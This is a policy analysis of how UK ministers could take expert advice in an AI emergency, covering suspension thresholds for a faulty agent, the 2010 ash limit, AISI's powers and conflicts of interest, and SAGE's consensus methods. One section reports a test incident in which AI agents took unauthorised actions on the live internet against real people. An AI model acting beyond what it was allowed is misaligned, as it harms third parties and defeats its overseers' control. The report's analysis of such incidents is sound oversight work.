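Suspend if p × e × L > C, or equivalently if p > C ÷ (e × L)

With these figures the right-hand side is 200 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 5%. This is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting. At a probability of 6%, ministers should suspend an agent even though it very probably has nothing wrong with it, because a missed fault would do much more harm than a false alarm.

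If ministers count the harm double, perhaps because it would fall on people who never chose to use the agent, L becomes £10 billion and the threshold drops to 2.5%. If AISI then puts the probability at 4%, ministers who count the harm once should leave the agent running and ministers who count it double should suspend it, even if they agree on every fact. Had AISI told them only that it did not believe the agent was faulty, which is a natural way to describe a 4% chance, it would have settled a question on which they could reasonably disagree. This illustrates Rudner's point. Jeffrey's remedy works here because a minister who is given the 4% figure can compare it with either threshold.

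### Waiting 48 hours for a test

So far we have assumed that ministers must suspend the agent now or never. Suppose instead that engineers can run a free test that will show conclusively within 48 hours whether the fault is real. If ministers wait for the result, they will suspend the agent only if necessary, but it may do damage in the meantime, so suspending it later averts a smaller share of the harm, w.

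Wait, then suspend if the fault is real: p × [C + (1 − w) × L]

Suspending now beats waiting when C + p × (1 − e) × L is less than p × C + p × (1 − w) × L. Moving every term that contains p to the right gives C < p × [C + (e − w) × L], and therefore:

Suspend now rather than wait if p > C ÷ [C + (e − w) × L]

If waiting cuts the share averted from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold is 200 ÷ (200 + 0.3 × 5,000), or about 11.8%. If waiting cuts it to 0.2, the threshold is 200 ÷ (200 + 0.6 × 5,000), or 6.25%. Waiting beats doing nothing at any probability above zero, because the test is free and even a late suspension averts far more harm than it costs. The choice is therefore between suspending now and waiting, and the old 5% threshold no longer applies.

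Suppose the probability is 8%. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of £400 million, and suspending now £280 million. Waiting has an expected cost of £216 million if a later suspension would still avert half the harm, but £336 million if it would avert only a fifth. Ministers should therefore wait in the first case and suspend now in the second. The choice depends on how much damage a faulty agent could do in two days, which is a technical question that ministers may not think to ask. Waiting for firmer evidence in March 2020 was harmful for the same reason, because the damage grew during the delay.

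Unlike the invented test, a real one might cost money or miss the fault, and either would make waiting less attractive. The list of options may also be too short. Suspending the agent only while the test runs would presumably cost much less than £200 million and might be better than all the other options, but ministers won't know that unless somebody works out the cost.

### Who supplies each input

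| Input | Who supplies it | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fault is real (p) | AI experts | How cautious to be when the evidence is thin |
| Share of harm averted, now or later (e and w) | AI experts, with people who know how fast a suspension takes effect | Which assumptions to make about the spread of damage |
| Cost of suspension (C) | Mixed: economists estimate it, ministers settle what it includes | Whose losses count |
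| Harm if the fault is real (L) | Mixed: experts estimate the damage, ministers settle how to value it | How to compare a cancelled operation with a lost sale |
| Extra weight on the harm | Ministers | How much worse it is to harm people who had no say |
| Rule for choosing | Ministers | How much to pay to avoid a disaster |
| List of options | Mixed: either side can add to it | What is worth considering at all |

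Inputs that mix technical estimates with political judgements are the most likely to mislead. An estimate of £5 billion in harm may include a price that somebody chose for missed hospital appointments, even though the total looks purely technical. Advisers can deal with this by first reporting the damage in non-money terms, such as how many hospitals would lose their records and for how long, and then showing the prices separately so that ministers can change them.

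The arithmetic assumes a rule for choosing, so the rule is easy to overlook. Minimising expected cost treats a certain loss of £200 million as equal to a 4% chance of losing £5 billion, and a government might reasonably fear the second more. Jeffrey discusses the most cautious alternative, minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented case, the worst outcome is £5 billion for doing nothing, £1.2 billion for suspending now, and at least £2.7 billion for waiting. A government that followed minimax would suspend the agent at once however small the probability, so it would hardly need AISI to estimate it. Jeffrey thought minimax far too cautious as a general policy but right in some circumstances, though he admitted he could not say which.

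Nobody would know these quantities accurately in the first hours of an incident, but ministers could still use the calculation to see which disagreements could change the decision. If AISI's experts put the probability anywhere between 20% and 60%, the whole range is above every threshold here, and the experts need not narrow it before ministers decide.

### The ash limit of April 2010

Regulators made a judgement of this kind in April 2010, when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over Europe. International guidance at the time was that pilots should avoid ash in any amount. *A history of ash and aviation*, by the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, quotes the wording as "avoid, avoid, avoid". Caution was reasonable, since ash had stopped all four engines of one jumbo jet in 1982 and another in 1989. But the rule was based on the assumption that aircraft could fly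 around the ash. They couldn't do that over Europe, and British airspace closed to commercial flights on 15 April.

The authorities asked the manufacturers how much ash their engines could tolerate. According to Jean-Pierre Mesure of the French regulator, as reported by the aviation news service AIN (2010), they answered, "We do not know; we have never tried." A working group of 60 organisations nevertheless soon produced a limit of two milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. Below that limit, the group expected neither danger nor off-putting costs, such as those from too many inspections or too much wear. The limit therefore combined a judgement about crashes with one about maintenance bills. Even at this limit, one common engine, which takes in 300 cubic metres of air a second, would take in about two kilograms of ash an hour.

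On 19 April, according to the CAA, some manufacturers still had not agreed to a new limit. At 17:30 the next day, the CAA's board held an emergency meeting and set two milligrams as "an acceptable safety limit". Airspace reopened at 22:00, and nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the decision. Tests can show what ash does to an engine, but calling a limit "acceptable" is a judgement about how much risk passengers should bear to get home.

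Public accounts made the limit sound more purely technical than it was. The CAA's chief executive described the restrictions in a statement as "accurate and evidence based". In June the transport minister Theresa Villiers told MPs that the new tolerance levels were "as determined by the engine manufacturers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010). By then the authorities had created a zone where aircraft could fly for a limited time in up to four milligrams, and Villiers said that the maximum had risen twentyfold since the start of the crisis. Over that period regulators had learned more about the engines, but they had also learned how much it cost to ground aircraft.

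The evidence was real but thin. Airliners flew without passengers, and engineers who inspected them afterwards found a little dust and no damage. However, AIN reports that the inspections missed some areas at the blade roots, and that nobody knew exactly how much ash the aircraft had flown through. *Alice's Adventures in Volcano Land (2017)*, an article by a traveller stranded in Frankfurt, calls the episode a "slow motion regulatory science disaster" and the closure an "unequal political contest" with airline money on one side.

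Ministers did not set the ash limit, and perhaps they shouldn't have. Lord Adonis, the transport secretary during the closure, told MPs that making safe flying rules for ash was clearly the regulator's job, as it was for fog and bird strikes, according to SASIG (2010), a group of local authorities interested in aviation. This is sensible for a familiar risk. Elected politicians can let a regulator decide how much risk is acceptable, and most passengers would rather not have a minister choosing ash limits. But the regulator then has to say openly that it made the choice. If a minister attributes the limit to the manufacturers, who had said they did not know, the public can't easily tell who decided, just as they couldn't when ministers said they were following the science.

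Engineers have since separated much of what the 2010 limit combined. *Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash* (Clarkson, 2024), a presentation by a Rolls-Royce engineer, plots how much ash engines met against how long they were in it, and distinguishes damage that costs money from damage that endangers the flight. Its chart labels two milligrams "A number agreed in 2010". Rolls-Royce now bases its guidance on total dose. An engine can spend an hour in four milligrams, or two hours in two, before it needs an inspection, and the company says this should not significantly reduce safety margins.

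The word "significantly" still involves a judgement, though a much smaller one. Clarkson also estimates the chance of the most dangerous combination of circumstances that the guidance permits, including worn engines and an aborted landing. He uses two sets of inputs, one "credibly pessimistic" and one "probably more realistic". The pessimistic set gives a chance of about one in a billion for each proposed flight into an ash cloud under controlled conditions, and the realistic set gives a chance hundreds of times smaller. Choosing the pessimistic set is a reasonable response to inductive risk when a mistake could bring down an aircraft. Because he prints both sets, a regulator who disagrees with that choice can use the realistic one.

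## Choosing the advisers for an AI emergency and setting their question

Ministers deciding whether to suspend a faulty AI agent would need advice on how likely the fault was and how fast the damage could spread. In December 2026 that advice would come mostly from AISI. Several other bodies could also claim a role in advising, and most of them are new or have recently come under different control.

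### Who would advise

AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 as part of a larger reorganisation, in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) puts the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. AISI's home page still describes it as a directorate of the old department. Small errors of this kind can cause weeks of delay. Hallett recounts that in January 2020 the Welsh Government's invitation to the first SAGE meeting on Covid-19 went to a chief scientific adviser whose job did not cover health. He did not go, and nobody from the Welsh Government attended SAGE until 11 February.

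AISI could tell ministers what the AI system is capable of, because it has probably tested that system or a similar one. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations under cyber attack, would know more about how an attack was spreading and how to stop it. The two already work together. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister in the House of Lords mentioning their joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for the most advanced AI. Neither body knows how long a hospital can manage without its records, so departments and regulators would have to supply that information.

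The AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up in the same reorganisation, would probably take part too, but its main job is to transform public services and promote growth with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it, and it reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Vallance chaired SAGE throughout Covid-19, and ministers who remember him as the government's chief scientist may take whatever he says about an incident as scientific advice, although he now chairs the body that promotes AI across government. If SAGE met, McLean would normally chair it.

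*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced another body on 30 November, a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. The announcement left open how the committee and COBR would divide the work in an emergency, and both could easily ask for advice on the same evening. COBR should probably run the response in the first days, since only COBR can activate SAGE, and hand over to the committee if the emergency lasts for months.

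Earlier in the year the government seemed to have no plan for coordinating any of this. Asked in a parliamentary question which mechanisms coordinated preparations for losing control of an AI system, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for more of it, but named no mechanism.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, begins to fill the gap. The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the government thinks could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it normally plans for. Ministers will also consider how to get near misses reported, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules should do more about AI systems that escape human control. So far, these are mostly promises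 to look into the problems. The most concrete measure extends a pilot scheme in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems.

At the end of November the Bill had not yet passed. It would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which may be too slow for an incident that spreads as quickly as predicted in the October announcement.

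### What AISI can demand from companies

AISI has no power to demand anything. In May, the Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had no regulatory power and that its researchers did not receive information about how companies train the leading models. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* described Britain's testing regime as voluntary and said the government had not committed to changing that. None of the main measures of 12 October gives AISI a new power. On 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

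Launching the October measures, Narayan (2026) recalled in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. He concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI has far more experts than the inspectorate had, but the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, and AISI has no equivalent right to inspect AI companies.

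During an incident, the best evidence would often be the company's records of what its system had done. The company would have good reasons to hand them over quickly, including protecting its reputation and stopping the damage, but its lawyers would worry about lawsuits. If the records arrived late or incomplete, AISI could tell ministers but could not compel the company to produce the rest.

Britain also depends on decisions made in Washington. Before AISI began testing the latest generation of models in October, it had to "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", in the Cabinet Office's words. A peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, warned in the Lords exchange that access to American models might be restricted.

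The closest American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The department set it up to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, so it too was designed to rely on their goodwill. But it belongs to the government that has legal authority over most of the leading companies.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, allowing the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. The Act gives the AI Office a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Britain has more experience of testing than most governments, but in an emergency its officials could ask a developer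 for answers but not require them.

### Advisers with two jobs

In Northern Ireland, as in AI, a few people held most of the expertise, so Hallett's criticism of the arrangements there is directly relevant to AI. McBride, the Chief Medical Officer, was closely tied to the Department of Health. He had once been its most senior civil servant while Chief Medical Officer, and during the pandemic he sat on its board and oversaw the Public Health Agency on its behalf. Hallett found it hard to see how the department's interests could fail to affect his advice to the Executive, the devolved cabinet, though she did not accuse him of distorting that advice.

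The Executive had no medical adviser of its own whose advice it could compare with McBride's. Its scientific advice came through the health minister, and through McBride and Professor Ian Young, the department's chief scientific adviser. The department at times treated the Executive as an obstacle. Hallett thought independent advice might have helped people across government reach a shared understanding earlier and plan better. The arrangement also had a practical drawback, because Young was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020 and Northern Ireland did not get its own scientific group until 27 April, after his return.

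The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce. The institute assesses danger, while the Taskforce delivers the prime minister's AI agenda, including growth and the adoption of AI in public services. If the institute found a fault in a system that the Taskforce had just helped to install in hundreds of job centres, Leung would be vice-chair of the body reporting the fault and an adviser to the body embarrassed by it.

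On the evidence so far, Leung's position is less troubling than McBride's was. Hallett recommended removing his managerial responsibilities, and the government describes both of Leung's new roles as giving strategic advice. Her previous roles were closer to his. Until the end of September she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Narayan's tribute credits her with establishing AI Growth Zones as well as building the institute. The overlap may also be useful, because a security specialist inside the Taskforce could stop a bad deployment before it happens, and complete separation might mean that the people promoting AI never hear from the people testing it.

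The most important safeguard in an emergency is a separate route to ministers. AISI's directors should give its assessment to COBR themselves, in AISI's name, and the Taskforce should give its view separately. Leung should say at the start of any meeting which body she is speaking for, and if the incident involves a system that the Taskforce has promoted, she should leave AISI's assessment to her colleagues. She has also taken a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and it would be sensible to publish any funding from AI companies connected with the fellowship.

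### People who have worked for AI companies

Many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, used to, or could. AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Their choice is reassuring about their motives, but it also means that many of them could take such a job later, and an adviser who hopes to work for a company has some reason not to annoy it.

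Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic, and The Star reports that he sold investments to avoid a conflict of interest. Financial conflicts are easier to resolve than those involving friendships or future careers, because an adviser can sell shares. Conflicts can also arise after someone has stopped advising. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In a letter, the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

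In an emergency, anyone should be allowed to supply facts, but nobody with a recent or prospective interest in a company should help write the judgement on that company's system. The company's engineers would explain how the system worked, and others would assess how dangerous it was. This would be better than excluding everyone with a connection to industry, which would leave ministers with advisers who knew less. The rule will be hard to apply when only a few people understand a system, and ministers should at least know when an exception has been made.

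Advisers with no conflicts of interest can still be too alike. Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE tended to choose experts it already knew. One participant, Dr Leon Danon, said that modellers from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, which he thought made its advice less robust. Professor Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said there had been no time for a systematic search. Hallett recommends that the Government Office for Science keep a register of willing experts for many kinds of emergency, and refresh it through open calls. For AI, the register should include people who run hospital networks, payment systems and power grids, since people who test AI models may never have seen one of these systems fail. Whitty warned against inviting every possible group, because a very large meeting leaves less room for argument. With a register,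 the chair can keep the meeting small by picking a dozen suitable people from a long list.

### When the adviser caused the incident

AISI had an emergency in July 2026, less than a week after the government announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the activity began on 25 July and that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

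The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI designed the test. It switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately gave the agents internet access. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI did not explicitly tell the agents what they must not do online. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quotes the institute's admission that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI also accepted that live monitoring would have revealed it sooner.

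If the agents had done serious damage, ministers would have needed urgent advice from AISI, which had started them, because its staff knew which models were running, what access they had and how to shut them down. But AISI also had an interest in how ministers understood the event, since it would look better if they blamed a model's surprising behaviour rather than a badly secured test. Ministers might only need to stop the test if it was at fault, but they might need to worry about everyone else using the model if the model was the cause.

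AISI seems to have handled the actual incident openly. It published its report within a week, and according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), those it brought in included the NCSC, CAISI, the models' developers and GitHub, a code-sharing site. In October AISI (2026) published an investigation into why one of Anthropic's models had acted as it did, and noted that Anthropic had carried out its own. Each organisation looks better if more of the fault lies with the other, so their accounts are more convincing where they agree, though neither is independent.

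In a worse case, AISI should act as a witness. It would supply the records and answer questions immediately, while somebody else chaired the group and wrote the assessment for ministers. The NCSC would be the natural choice for a cyber incident, and McLean could call a precautionary SAGE for anything broader. Britain already investigates air accidents through a branch separate from the Civil Aviation Authority, partly because the regulator's own rules may have contributed to a crash.

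After the incident, AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing only around the start of October. The pause was right, but for about two months the government had less fresh evidence about the abilities that had just caused trouble. A second team able to run such tests, perhaps at the NCSC, would reduce the risk of another gap in evidence.

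### What went wrong with the questions in 2020

Good advisers are of limited use unless someone asks them questions they can answer. Hallett found that some requests for advice in the first months of Covid-19 were too narrow and others too broad. Vallance said the government often asked questions that were "too granular for the evidence that was available", and requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O. NERVTAG, a standing committee on respiratory viruses, received some questions that were too broad, and early requests to SPI-B were sometimes vague. Advisers often had to ask what a question meant, which delayed the answer.

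Someone who does not know what the evidence can support can easily ask advisers a question that is too narrow or too vague. In an AI incident, a question that is too narrow might be "How many GP surgeries will be offline by Thursday if we suspend the agent at six o'clock?", and one that is too vague might be "Is this system safe?"

Departments also bypassed the official channel and approached SAGE's subgroups directly. Professor Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on how the virus spread through indoor spaces and other environments, said such requests often came from the Cabinet Office with "almost impossible timescales". The Cabinet Office was also responsible for the official channel. AISI would be very exposed to direct requests, because it is small and well known in Whitehall, and every department with an AI system would want to know whether its system was affected.

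Advisers did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. Dr Robert Hoyle, a scientific adviser in Wales, asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. The answer was essentially "to reduce harm or harms", and he told the Inquiry it never became much clearer. An adviser can't use an objective like that to decide which measures to study, since almost every measure reduces some harm and causes another.

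Things improved from the summer of 2020, when the Government Office for Science and the Covid-19 Taskforce began to sort and track requests. From December the head of the Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable. Wales introduced a formal process for its advisory group only in March 2021, and Public Health Wales has no complete record of the advice it gave ministers in the early months.

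Hallett proposes four remedies. Governments should set up clear channels for commissions and use them. Somebody should refine, prioritise and screen each request, so that it is clear and within the group's remit. Officials should track requests and answers to avoid duplication and delay. Advisers should understand the government's strategy and objectives. She also endorses Whitty's suggestion of a central clearinghouse, where senior scientists and policymakers would jointly sort requests.

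These remedies would suit an AI emergency, except that a clearinghouse that takes half a day to refine a question may be too slow for an incident that spreads in hours. Two people on call in COBR, a scientist and a policy official, could refine questions by telephone if they had the authority to refuse bad ones. Refusing will sometimes be awkward, particularly when the question comes from a minister, but it lets advisers spend the first evening on questions they can answer.

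### Raising an alarm unasked

One risk of an orderly commissioning system is that advisers wait to be asked. The Scottish government's Covid-19 advisory group offered advice without a commission eight times, on subjects ranging from testing to how to communicate risk. Its chair, Professor Andrew Morris, thought this freedom was a strength of an independent group. Much of SPI-M-O's work was also uncommissioned, because the modellers brought their own analyses to meetings.

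Other advisers had less opportunity to give their views. Public Health Wales usually advised ministers through the Chief Medical Officer. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, told the Inquiry he could not rule out that hearing its view more directly would have changed what the Welsh government did. In Scotland, Professor David Crossman, the chief scientist for health, played no part in the response until March 2020. He doubted that anyone would have listened if he had been more vocal.

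The EU's scientific panel has a legal right to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. The panel must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company that provides the model. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

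In Britain AISI's directors can write to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. A letter is useful, but its effect depends on the recipient's goodwill. AISI should have a standing right to send a written alert to the prime minister and McLean together, and a minister should have to reply in writing within a fixed time, perhaps six hours. McLean needs a copy because she can call a precautionary SAGE even if ministers are unconvinced. If advisers send too many alerts, people will stop reading them. That risk seems acceptable because ministers would only have to consider the danger and reply, and they could reply that they have decided to do nothing.

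### Five questions for the first hours

The first commission should begin with two or three sentences from ministers about what they want. They might write, "Our first aim is to prevent deaths, and our second is to keep hospitals and payments working. We have not ruled anything out." If they have ruled something out, they should say so, so that advisers don't have to guess. Five questions could follow.

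1. What has happened, and which parts of that do you know directly? The advisers should separate what they have seen in records from what they infer or have heard from a company. They should also say how sure they are that AI is involved. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, while the investigation was still going on.

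2. If we do nothing, how much worse could it be in six hours, in a day and in two days? This tells ministers how long they have. The times should be fixed in advance, so that advisers working separately give answers that can be compared.

3. What could we do now, including things you assume we would refuse? For each measure ministers need to know how much harm it would probably prevent, how soon it would take effect, whether they could reverse it and what damage it might do itself. In early 2020 the second half of the question might have brought a lockdown to ministers' attention sooner.

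4. What could you find out by waiting, how long would it take, and what could go wrong in the meantime? "We need more data" is not an adequate answer. "We can test the fault by tomorrow evening, and by then it could reach another 40 hospitals" is one that a minister can use.

5. Whose word are you relying on, and who without a stake in the answer could check it? If the evidence comes only from the company that built the system, or from AISI about one of its own tests, ministers should hear that before they decide. They may still have to act on it, but they can ask another team to start checking the same night.

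## Reaching a group view without hiding disagreement

If you ask a dozen experts how much worse an incident could get by tomorrow, they will probably give several answers. During Covid-19, SAGE would discuss the evidence and send ministers a single statement. People who took part still disagree about whether these statements gave ministers enough information.

### How SAGE arrived at one statement

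Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the swine flu pandemic, recommended in July 2010 that governments across the UK should receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". According to Hallett, SAGE's consensus approach was devised in response.

Dr Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) during the pandemic, described how SAGE reached a consensus in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023). After each agenda item, the chair summed up what he thought the group had concluded. If anyone disagreed, the group discussed it further and the chair summed up again. The secretariat then wrote the minutes as a consensus statement summarising the group's central view, and the co-chairs signed them off. The secretariat very rarely sent participants a draft for comment, though a few asked for changes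 afterwards and got them. Wainwright contrasted this with the IPCC, which also works by consensus but can take years, while SAGE had hours.

Under this method, an expert who said nothing counted as agreeing. To register a doubt, a participant had to contradict the chair's summary aloud, in a crowded meeting, before the group moved to the next item. Some people find that much easier than others. GO-Science's *SAGE Checkpoint Review*, an internal exercise from the middle of the pandemic, recorded a concern that similar participants made most of the contributions.

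SAGE's leaders used "consensus" in a fairly modest sense. Whitty said SAGE should offer a central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it, and should claim agreement only where scientists agreed. McLean told the Inquiry that consensus was not the same as compromise. If half the modellers think cases double every three days and half think every six, a compromise might be four and a half days, which none of them believes.

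### What the minutes left out

Woolhouse thinks the minutes often failed to do this. He belonged to the modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, but told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he never attended SAGE. Hallett records that he thought the advisers valued agreement too highly and gave dissenting opinions too little weight. He argued that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards one course of action.

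In January 2020, Woolhouse emailed Farrar and Ferguson his calculation, based on World Health Organization figures, that almost half the UK might catch the virus in about a year and overwhelm the health system. Both shared his alarm. But Farrar also believed that many infected people had no symptoms and were passing the virus on, whereas Woolhouse says he didn't know at the time. If Farrar was right, isolating people with symptoms could not stop this virus as it had stopped SARS in 2003. A consensus statement that experts expected a pandemic would have been accurate, but it would have hidden their different views on whether people without symptoms were spreading the virus, and the choice of response depended on that.

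By contrast, two House of Commons committees found in October 2021 that advisers and ministers had agreed too readily on managing the spread of the virus instead of stopping it. The committees thought this showed "a degree of groupthink", Research Professional News reported, meaning that a close group had stopped testing its shared view. They wanted structured challenge from outside, including from other countries and disciplines.

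Woolhouse complains that ministers did not hear the dissent that existed, while the MPs complain that there was too little dissent. Fuller minutes would address only Woolhouse's complaint. On 13 March 2020 SAGE's participants were unanimous that suppressing the virus would cause a second peak, so there were no minority views on that point to record. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) raised a similar problem when it asked how far the advisers had accepted limits such as testing capacity rather than trying to change them. People who all share an assumption like that are unlikely to notice it.

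Agreement alone does not prove groupthink. Scientists looking at the same poor data may agree because the data support one conclusion. The dissenters did not all lean in the same direction either. Woolhouse, who wanted minority views heard, thought the MPs were "too simplistic" in concluding that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives.

### The case for a single view

Professor Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave the Inquiry the best argument for consensus. If Vallance and Whitty had handed the prime minister a range of opinions, he said, the prime minister would inevitably have asked which one to listen to. The country would then have depended on one person's view instead of a view that many people had tested.

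Professor Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus added "at most two calendar days". Hallett thought the delay worthwhile, and for most of the pandemic it surely was. In mid-March 2020, though, cases may have been doubling every three to four days, and at that rate infections would grow by 40% to 60% in two days. In an AI incident that spreads in hours, two days would be far too long.

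Van-Tam argues persuasively against giving a prime minister unsorted opinions, but advisers can report a serious minority view without doing that. The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups normally gave a consensus too, and said so in their advice when they could not reach one. Whitty accepted that losing minority views was a "potential weakness" of SAGE's minutes, but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers in person, and that officials from departments could listen to the whole debate. Hallett replied that a briefing helps only the people in the room and those who read a note of it. She also doubted whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

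She concluded that consensus had worked, on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. She wrote that future minutes should state how confident the group is, highlight uncertainties more clearly and explain their causes. Similarly, GO-Science (2024) had argued in its closing submission that SAGE needed refinement but no fundamental change. However, her advice about minutes is not one of her 19 formal recommendations. The UK Government (2026) concentrated on those 19 in its response and passed her other findings to policy teams. Much of what she wants is already in SAGE's 2024 guidance, so the next chair could simply do it.

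### Recording dissent and assigning a critic

The easiest improvement is to record minority views. Before closing an item, the chair asks whether anyone would give ministers a materially different answer. The secretary writes down that answer, how many people hold it and what evidence they rely on, and one of those people checks the wording before the minutes go out. This takes perhaps ten minutes. To keep the record short, the chair can limit it to disagreements that might change what ministers do.

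When nobody disagrees, it can help if the chair asks one participant to argue that the draft is wrong. This critic picks the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, and says what the group should expect to see by the next day if it is false. The group then has to answer the critic or change the draft. In mid-March 2020, a critic might have asked how anyone knew that cases were doubling only every five or six days.

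People discount a critic who is obviously playing a part. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an experimental comparison in which a real dissenter stimulated better thinking than someone assigned to dissent. The chair should therefore choose a person who already has doubts, or phone someone outside the group who does.

### Estimating alone, then together

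Structured elicitation is a more formal method for questions with numerical answers. One version, the IDEA protocol, works as follows.

1. Everyone receives the same question and the same evidence. The question must be one that events will eventually settle, such as "How many hospitals will have lost access to their records by noon tomorrow?"
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest plausible answer, the highest, a best estimate, and how likely the range is to contain the truth.
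3. A facilitator shows everybody the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ. Often some people have read the question differently or know something the others don't.
4. Each expert privately estimates again, and the facilitator combines the results.

When people write down their estimates before the discussion, a junior analyst cannot just copy the professor's number. Estimating again afterwards lets people change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues. Nobody has to agree at the end, so the remaining spread of estimates shows how much the group still disagrees.

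Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method by asking 76 participants, working remotely in eight groups, to make estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. Groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both.

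Organisers can also weight the experts by skill. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, they first test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who do well. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that this did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, on a measure that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. Cooke was assessing his own method, however. Good test questions also take time to write, so a plain average is probably the realistic choice on the first night of an emergency.

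None of this helps when the experts are all wrong in the same direction. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts for four predictions about the end of the year, each as a range with a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-judged ranges would have contained about three of the four answers, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average. The experts also substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. They did better than the public, but averaging their answers would still have given ministers too low a figure.

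### The meeting of 20 September 2020

By September 2020 infections were climbing again. The *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), from 17 September, record SAGE's consensus that no single measure was likely to reverse the rise and that the country needed a package of measures. Johnson was increasingly sceptical about new restrictions and interested in scientists who opposed them. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Vallance says that he, Whitty and Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, proposed that the prime minister hear from those scientists directly.

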